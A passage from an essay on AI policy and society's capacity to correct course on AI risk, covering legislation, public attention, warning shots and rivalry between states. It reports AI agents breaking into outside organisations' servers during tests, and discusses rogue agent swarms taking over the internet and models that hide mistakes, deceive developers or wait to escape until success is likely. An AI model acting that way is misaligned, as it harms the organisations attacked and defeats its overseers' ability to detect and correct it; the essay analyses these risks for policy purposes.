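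New York's RAISE Act was weakened in a similar way. The legislature's version banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to drop the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

Newsom signed many more laws in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Two set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors. Thirteen protect children online, including one that requires companies offering companion chatbots to undergo outside child safety audits. Seven deal with data centres' energy and water.

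Congress has spent much of its time on AI arguing over whether to block state regulation. In July 2025, a proposed freeze on state AI regulation collapsed after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a compromise within a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

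The following month, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan as a co-sponsor. It would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report safety incidents, under one national standard (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)).

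On 19 November, 16 days after the election, Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, report that its federal rules would be a minimum for the states, and that it would cover catastrophic risks from AI that improves itself. The election may have strengthened the bill. Another possible cause is an estimate by the research group METR, earlier that month, that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled in a year, largely because AI was helping to build AI.

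Anthropic's own draft was weaker than the company's reputation for caution would suggest. Anthropic circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. The Next Web reported that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only if it proved in court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. After safety advocates protested, Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

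Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September, would outlaw AI that surpasses humans, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason reported that by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

In July 2026 the European Union postponed the duties that its general AI law sets for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The delay is 16 months for some systems and a year for others. Businesses had asked for more time, and the technical standards weren't ready. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The EU's separate safety duties for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

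| Measure | Main danger it addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order | The most powerful models | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | The most powerful models | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | The most powerful models | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The most powerful models | Signed in weaker form, due to take effect in January 2027 |
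| California's audits of companion chatbots | Harm to children | Signed in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The most powerful models | Revised, not passed |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The most powerful models | Under revision |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that surpasses humans | Introduced, not passed |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | Unfair or faulty decisions about people | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
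| EU ban on "nudification" apps | Fake sexual images | In force since 2 December 2026 |

American legislators have acted most firmly where they can identify a victim, such as a child harmed by a chatbot. They have required developers of the most powerful models to disclose more, but have not passed a law that lets officials keep such a model off the market until it passes a safety test.

### Why majorities lose, and when they win

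Even a proposal as popular as independent safety standards for AI companies can easily fail. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. Only 43 per cent of the changes that about four in five people favoured took effect within four years.

Gilens and Page blamed the influence of rich people and organised interests. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about nine in ten proposals, and that the middle class got its way nearly half the time when the two disagreed. On that reading, inertia explains more than money does. A new law must get past a committee, two chambers and a president, and opponents can block it at any of these stages.

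The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups so often manage to block laws. If a safety law cost five developers $1 billion each and was worth $50 to each of 260 million adults, the public would gain $13 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion. Each company would still hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone would spend a day studying a bill to gain $50, especially since the law would protect them whether they helped or not. Meta spent $5.8 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

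Olson's argument is weaker when the small group is divided. Anthropic paid for campaigns in favour of regulation while OpenAI's president paid for campaigns against it, so legislators could no longer expect all the industry's money to back one side. Voters then depend on a company whose interests only partly match theirs, as Anthropic's draft bill showed. Companies can also use their access to politicians to get what campaign spending doesn't get them. In September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits that relies on the companies' own promises. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, cites a Semafor report that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the accord.

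Lobbyists also benefit when the public pays little attention to an issue. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that companies usually win on technical matters that few people follow, and lose much of this advantage once the public starts to pay attention. AI drew much more attention in 2026. In September a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that went viral, and several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. The next month, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about such incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Still, under 1 per cent of voters name AI as their main issue, so a legislator can attend a hearing on a bill and then let it die with little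 electoral risk.

AI safety is a popular cause, but partisanship could leave it with the support of only one party. Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and blamed Democrats for them. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described agreement as elusive while Trump remained opposed to regulation. But Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress showed the two parties close together on AI safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Florida's Republican attorney general advertised his lawsuit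 against OpenAI during his campaign.

In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expect the Democrats to divide despite their victory, because the party's new members hold very different views and need results that voters will feel in their daily lives by 2028. Lower electricity bills would meet that need much better than a test for deceptive models.

The president's veto is the hardest obstacle to remove. With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that can end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, if everybody voted. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because Trump hates losing and the companies are toning down their opposition. In September, Trump went from calling the fear of AI a "SICK conspiracy" to signing the accord within about two weeks, but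 the accord needed no law and the companies had helped to write it.

Voters can turn to their states when a president is reluctant to regulate AI. On 18 November, a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned recommended giving California the power to limit AI that improves itself and to order emergency shutdowns. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a weaker bill. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to start work on the recommendations with the legislature in January. A federal law could still override any rules the state adopts.

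### Barnett's forecast so far

Barnett gave a 60 to 90 per cent chance that America would have rules for detecting deception in the most powerful models before 2035. No such federal rule existed by December 2026, with eight years left. The closest is a clause in California's SB 53, which requires a developer to tell the state if its model deceives it to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The clause requires developers to report deception that someone has already noticed, while Barnett expected rules for finding it.

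He was right that people would not ignore the arrival of powerful AI. They became alarmed while the damage was still limited, and the incidents of September 2026 were roughly the weaker, earlier dangers he thought would prompt a response. He was too confident that officials would follow. The order he relied on ended when the president changed, and for nearly two years the federal government tried harder to prevent AI rules than to write them. The federal problem so far has been too little regulation, rather than the bad regulation he worried about, though a town that bans data centres over its electricity bills comes close to the clumsy reaction he feared.

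The forecast will come true only if Congress requires safety tests before 2035 and those tests include a serious search for deception. The second condition has received much less attention than the first. Someone who gives an 85 per cent chance that Congress will require the tests, and a 75 per cent chance that they would then include such a search, should put the total at about 64 per cent, near the bottom of Barnett's range. The election is a reason to raise the first number, but hardly any of the voters who produced that result were asking for a search for deception.

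## Could the correction come too late?

Self-correction works by learning from failure. Drug laws improved after thalidomide, and car design after decades of crashes, because people could see the victims and enough people survived to demand something better. For the same process to work with AI, there must be failures that people notice, can recover from enough to respond to, and experience well before the worst ones. Researchers disagree about whether such failures will occur and how quickly anyone would act on them.

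### The missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event will ever make everybody realize at once that it is time to act. He began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Three in four students responded to the smoke when they were alone, but only one in ten did when they sat with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

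Yudkowsky attributes this to a fear of looking foolish. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, but when an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expected leading AI researchers to treat AGI as distant until they could personally see how to build it, which would leave little time to prepare.

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes such an alarm from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could have been a fire alarm, but only if people had agreed beforehand that human-level AI would soon follow. They hadn't, and when systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, most people carried on as before. They had done the same when computers mastered chess and Go.

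Barnett replies that gradual progress gives people repeated warnings, so they don't need an alarm. In a 2011 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", a system that a small team builds out of sight and that then improves itself within weeks or hours. In that case, the public would have nothing to react to. But companies have developed AI over many years and sold each generation to the public, so people can study the faults of one system before a stronger one arrives.

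Events since 2023 count against the basement story, at least in its original form. They fit Yudkowsky's claim about alarms better, because public attention has not risen steadily with the danger. Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive and Daniela Amodei's brother, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024 and that a backlash followed. He thought some of the least sensible voices were the loudest during the peak. By January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he believed people were talking mostly about AI's opportunities even though real danger was considerably closer than in 2023.

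### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They included the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing internally. Days later, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) notes that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. The internal models also show that part of the basement story still holds, since the public can't watch a system that a company hasn't released.

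The debate reached the wider public in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer, and that developers must slow down to let safety work keep up. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

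Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. He also wanted democracies to agree on safety standards and then seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman soon agreed that the industry should slow down, and promised similar access at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. For a few days, the leaders of competing companies could say without looking foolish that they were all going too fast, which is roughly what Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm would achieve.

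President Trump rejected the idea the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed "negative forces" for talking about "things that won't happen". He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins".

Others distrusted the source of the warning. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power at Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to want independent evidence but weaker reasons to dismiss the warning, because a danger can be real even if a company profits from it.

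No visible slowdown followed. By the end of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Their leaders may still have been sincere. Amodei had written that progress would still seem fast, and either company would have lost customers by slowing down much on its own. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies went slower than they would have without the warnings.

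Anthropic has tried to make its pace easier to judge. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing power. Anthropic also let METR, an outside evaluator, examine how much AI was speeding up its work. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, and it means companies may have the most reason to keep the best evidence of danger secret.

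### What a warning shot has to show

The July break-ins were warning shots in the ordinary sense, but they left a lot to argue about. A useful warning shot has to show that the AI's own behaviour caused the trouble. Because people had switched off some safeguards, anyone who doubts the danger can blame those people instead of the AI. Anyone who fears the danger can answer that people will switch off safeguards again, by mistake or to save money.

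The accident also has to resemble the danger people want to prevent. A suicide encouraged by a chatbot shows that AI can kill, but reveals little about whether people could lose control of AI. And somebody must be able to propose a remedy. The thalidomide scandal produced a good law partly because a bill was already before Congress.

People may draw the wrong lesson even from a clear accident. The company involved will usually fix the particular fault, and then everyone can say the problem is solved. If such accidents become common and do little damage, people may get used to them. Deception is a harder problem. A weak system that tries to escape will probably fail and be noticed, but a more capable one might wait until it was likely to succeed. Small warnings could then stop just as the danger became serious, so AI would seem to be getting safer.

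Covid-19 gives some support to both sides. In 2015, 186 people in South Korea caught MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. The country then changed its rules so that officials could approve tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first covid test on 4 February 2020, when it had fewer than 20 known cases. American officials spent most of that month with a faulty test. South Korea had learned from a small outbreak what most other countries had to learn during the pandemic. In many places, infections were doubling about every three days, so a two-week delay meant roughly 25 times as many infections.

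But covid was also a warning about worse pandemics, and governments have done much less about those. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future outbreaks. Congress, which had spent trillions on covid relief, never provided most of the money. In May 2025 members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States, but they postponed the hardest dispute, over sharing virus samples and vaccines. If millions of deaths did not make governments prioritize preventing the next pandemic, a few hacked servers may not make them prioritize preventing worse harm from AI.

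Doubters can also point to past false alarms. In 1976 the United States vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and hundreds of them developed a paralysing illness. Amodei's forecast runs to September 2027. If no swarm has taken over the internet by then, critics will cite him as a false prophet, even if his warning prompted the work that prevented a takeover. Schubert described this problem in his essay on sleepwalk bias.

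### How alarm fades

The economist Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) how Americans lose interest in a problem they haven't solved. He called this the issue-attention cycle, and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts worry about the problem while the public ignores it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can fix the problem quickly.
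3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and laws from the period of alarm often remain.

AI reached the third stage very quickly in September 2026. Amodei asked for a slowdown, and the next day Trump warned that America could lose its lead over China as a result. A slowdown would also hurt investors and users, so anyone who likes a chatbot or has a pension invested in technology companies has some reason to hope that the warnings are exaggerated.

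Downs expected concern about pollution to fade more slowly than concern about some other issues because people could see pollution, it threatened nearly everybody and they could blame a few companies. Much of this applies to AI, though more to data centres and layoffs than to a system that resists control. Concern about AI also came back in 2026 after fading, because the technology kept improving and producing new incidents. So the public may get several chances to act.

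The answer depends on how much officials can build during each period of public concern. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, at the height of alarm about pollution, and the law kept protecting people after their attention had moved on. Biden's order on AI safety did not last.

### The limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed pacing AI by limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and raise them only after showing that the safeguards are good enough.

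They suggested measuring progress with perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, had reported his proposal a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p* to each word that actually comes next, then over *N* words

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

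A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. The expression in brackets is called the loss, and a lower loss generally means a more capable model.

The education technology writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, since a company could accept "evolving" limits and then raise them when they became inconvenient. But the proposal would also make developers prove they are ready before they go further. American drug companies have worked under a rule like that since 1962, but the FDA decides whether their proof is good enough. OpenAI's proposal would need someone with similar power.

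Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's own record of loss and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must not allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to happen without human oversight. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems, which can make it much more capable.

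Kaplan therefore warned that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes a model powerful, that companies could easily game it and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop the first stage just short of the limit, spend the money it saved on the second stage, and end up with a more dangerous system that was still within the limit. In early December, almost three months after their leaders had agreed that they needed to slow down, the companies were still discussing what to measure.

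### Comparing the speeds

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had met it on 41.3 per cent.

That took 13 months. The 1962 drug law, the fastest major reform among the historical cases, came 11 months after thalidomide left the German market. Compulsory seat belts in new American cars and the Montreal Protocol each came 13 years after the first clear warning, and smoking took more than half a century to fall to its present level. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

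Rules can also go out of date soon after they pass. California's SB 53 defines the most advanced, or "frontier", models as those that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train. Fourteen months after the governor signed it, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Depending on how officials count the calculations, the law may not treat those models as frontier models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to test.

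A simple calculation shows when slow institutions can still succeed. Suppose the first warning shot does damage *h*, people could not recover from damage *H*, and the worst damage AI could do doubles every *d* months. A response that takes *T* months arrives in time if

$$T < d\,\log_2\frac{H}{h}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the first warning costs $10 million and the point of no return comes at $10 trillion in damage. The damage would have to double about 20 times to get from one to the other. If it doubled every six months, society would have ten years, and even a slow legislature could act in time, but if it doubled every month, society would have only 20 months. The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Barnett therefore depends heavily on how far apart the first warning and the point of no return are, and on how fast AI improves.

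Amodei's fear implies that damage would grow very fast. If the July break-ins had cost $10 million, damage of $300 billion a year later would mean a doubling about every three and a half weeks. At that rate, the 20 doublings would take 16 months. If Congress passed a law in mid-2027 and gave companies six months to comply, it would take effect 18 months after the break-ins, which would be too late.

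This comparison may be too gloomy for several reasons. The Remote Labor Index measures what AI can do, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor argue that harm depends on how people use it, and most organisations adopt new technology slowly. Test scores also can't rise above 100 per cent. And some responses come much faster than a new law. OpenAI rewrote its Pentagon contract in three days, and California could suspend Cruise's permits 22 days after a crash because an agency already had the power to do so. Few agencies have such powers over the most capable models, and granting them before an accident would shorten the delay more than almost anything officials could do afterwards.

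### Problems that nobody can see

Safety researchers argue that some improvements in safety might make the world less safe, which would make the speed of correction matter more. They call a problem legible if company leaders and officials can recognise and understand it, and illegible if they can't. Company leaders are unlikely to release a system, and officials are unlikely to allow its release, while they can see a serious problem with it. Solving the legible problems removes that reason to wait, so the system goes on sale with its illegible problems unsolved.

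For example, suppose an AI agent often deletes customers' files, which everyone can see, and also tends to hide its mistakes, which nobody has noticed. Researchers will need five years to find and fix the second fault, and people won't use the agent until the first is fixed. If that takes three years, people will use the agent for two years while it still hides its mistakes. If public pressure gets the first fault fixed in one year, they will use it in that state for four.

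OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests revealed a problem, which supports the first step of this argument. Buyers and voters mostly press companies to fix the faults they can see, so strong public concern could make the effect worse. It could also direct money and talent away from faults nobody is complaining about.

One reply is that companies don't always wait for visible faults to be fixed. People can be very good at overlooking a problem when their careers depend on it, and they may release a system with faults that anyone could understand. Fixing those faults then prevents harm without bringing the release forward. The argument that fixes lead to earlier release is strongest for the most cautious companies, which is uncomfortable for anyone who wants every company to be as cautious.

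Work on obvious problems can also help with hidden ones. A tool that reads a model's internal calculations to find out why it deletes files might reveal that it hides mistakes. Researchers can make hidden problems visible too, as Anthropic did when it gave a model a secret goal and asked teams to find it. Once officials have seen a convincing demonstration of hidden dishonesty, they can demand a test for it, and the pressure that might have sped up a release would delay it instead. Research that exposes hidden dangers is therefore very valuable to anyone who wants self-correction to work.

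### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a more unsettling argument. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and a fall from higher up might kill her, while a fall now might break an ankle.

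Cappelen and colleagues then apply the climber argument to AI. The premises are that a serious failure will happen at some point, that failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, that safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful, and that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't adopt the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to every precaution. It doesn't count against sterilising a scalpel, for example, because a scalpel doesn't become more dangerous with each successful operation. They present the argument as a puzzle because each premise seems plausible but the conclusion is hard to believe.

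Some arithmetic shows how the effect can arise. Say that a failure would do 1 unit of damage today and that this grows by half every year. With a yearly chance of failure *f* and no end to the process, the expected damage from the first failure is

$$\frac{1.5f}{1-1.5(1-f)},$$

as long as 1.5(1 − *f*) is less than 1. The last column of the table assumes instead that researchers find a lasting solution after five years.

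| Yearly chance of failure | Expected damage if the process never ends | Expected damage if a solution arrives after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 10% | Grows without limit | 1.5 |

In this example, if failure is inevitable, safety work that cuts its yearly chance from 50 to 40 per cent doubles the expected damage. If a solution is coming, the same small cut still increases the damage slightly, but a cut to 10 per cent reduces the damage by about a third.

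Much therefore depends on whether people can find a lasting solution, which Cappelen and colleagues doubt. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety takes far more precision than destruction does. They compare it to a dart player who has to hit an ever smaller part of the bullseye. They also think that using powerful AI to protect people wouldn't solve the problem, because even a brief period in which AI's ability to do harm exceeded that protection could be enough for a disaster. These are reasons to expect trouble, but they don't show that failure is certain. People have possessed thousands of nuclear weapons for decades without a nuclear war, although nobody knows how much of that was luck.

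Another reply is that people can limit the damage when a system fails, which is the aim of Kapoor and Narayanan's proposals for resilience. If hospitals and power grids can keep running during an attack, a later failure need not do more damage than an earlier one.

For self-correction, the most important reply concerns learning. People can learn how to prevent a large accident without any real victims. This matters because small accidents can teach the same lesson, which seems to favour letting them happen. Airlines learn from near misses that pilots report, and AI developers can learn from a model that tries to escape from a sealed test. Developers would have to publish what they find for the public to learn from it too. Real accidents don't guarantee learning either. Governments neglected prevention for years after covid, and withholding safety measures so that people learn from accidents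 is a poor plan if nobody will explain why the accidents happened.

### Rivalry between states

American voters can't vote in China, where citizens can't vote out their government. Even if one country corrected its course in time, others could continue. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) considers major safety laws or global cooperation unlikely before a serious incident, given Trump's opposition, a divided Congress and China's separate approach to governing AI.

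Countries face an externality much like the one companies face. Suppose slowing down would cost Americans $1 trillion and save the world $5 trillion in expected damage, spread evenly over the world's population. Americans make up about 4 per cent of that population, so their share of the savings would be only $200 billion. A government that cared only about its own citizens would refuse, though each government would be better off if they all slowed down.

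Trump's objection makes sense if the main danger is that China will use advanced AI against the United States. It is much weaker if the danger is that nobody can control the system, because the country that builds it first will then lose control of it first. A lead can also give a country time to test its models. A country that was nine months ahead could test for three months and still be six months ahead, provided that its rival couldn't steal the model or catch up by copying it. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, wants to protect that lead by blocking sales of the best chips to China, and she also wants a law that would let the US government stop unsafe models. China might reasonably see the chip ban as an attempt to win the race rather than to make it safer.

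The public is less concerned than the president about competing with China over AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half of Americans considered this competition highly important, far fewer than the share who said the same about keeping AI under human control. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Voters might therefore forgive a president who slowed down, at least until a Chinese company released a better AI system.

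Rival states have sometimes agreed to limit a dangerous technology. In the 1950s, people in many countries became alarmed about radioactive fallout from nuclear tests, and researchers found strontium-90 from the bombs in children's teeth. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Ten months later, the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Soviet leaders didn't face free elections, but they feared nuclear war as other leaders did.

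The treaty stopped most of the fallout that had frightened people. But France and China refused to sign, and the countries that did sign moved their tests underground and kept building bombs. They had left underground tests out because they couldn't agree on inspections, whereas explosions in the atmosphere could be detected from abroad with the right instruments. Training an AI model produces no fallout, and although a satellite can photograph a large data centre, it can't show what a company is training inside. Governments that wanted to limit AI would therefore have to agree on inspections, which they failed to do in 1963.
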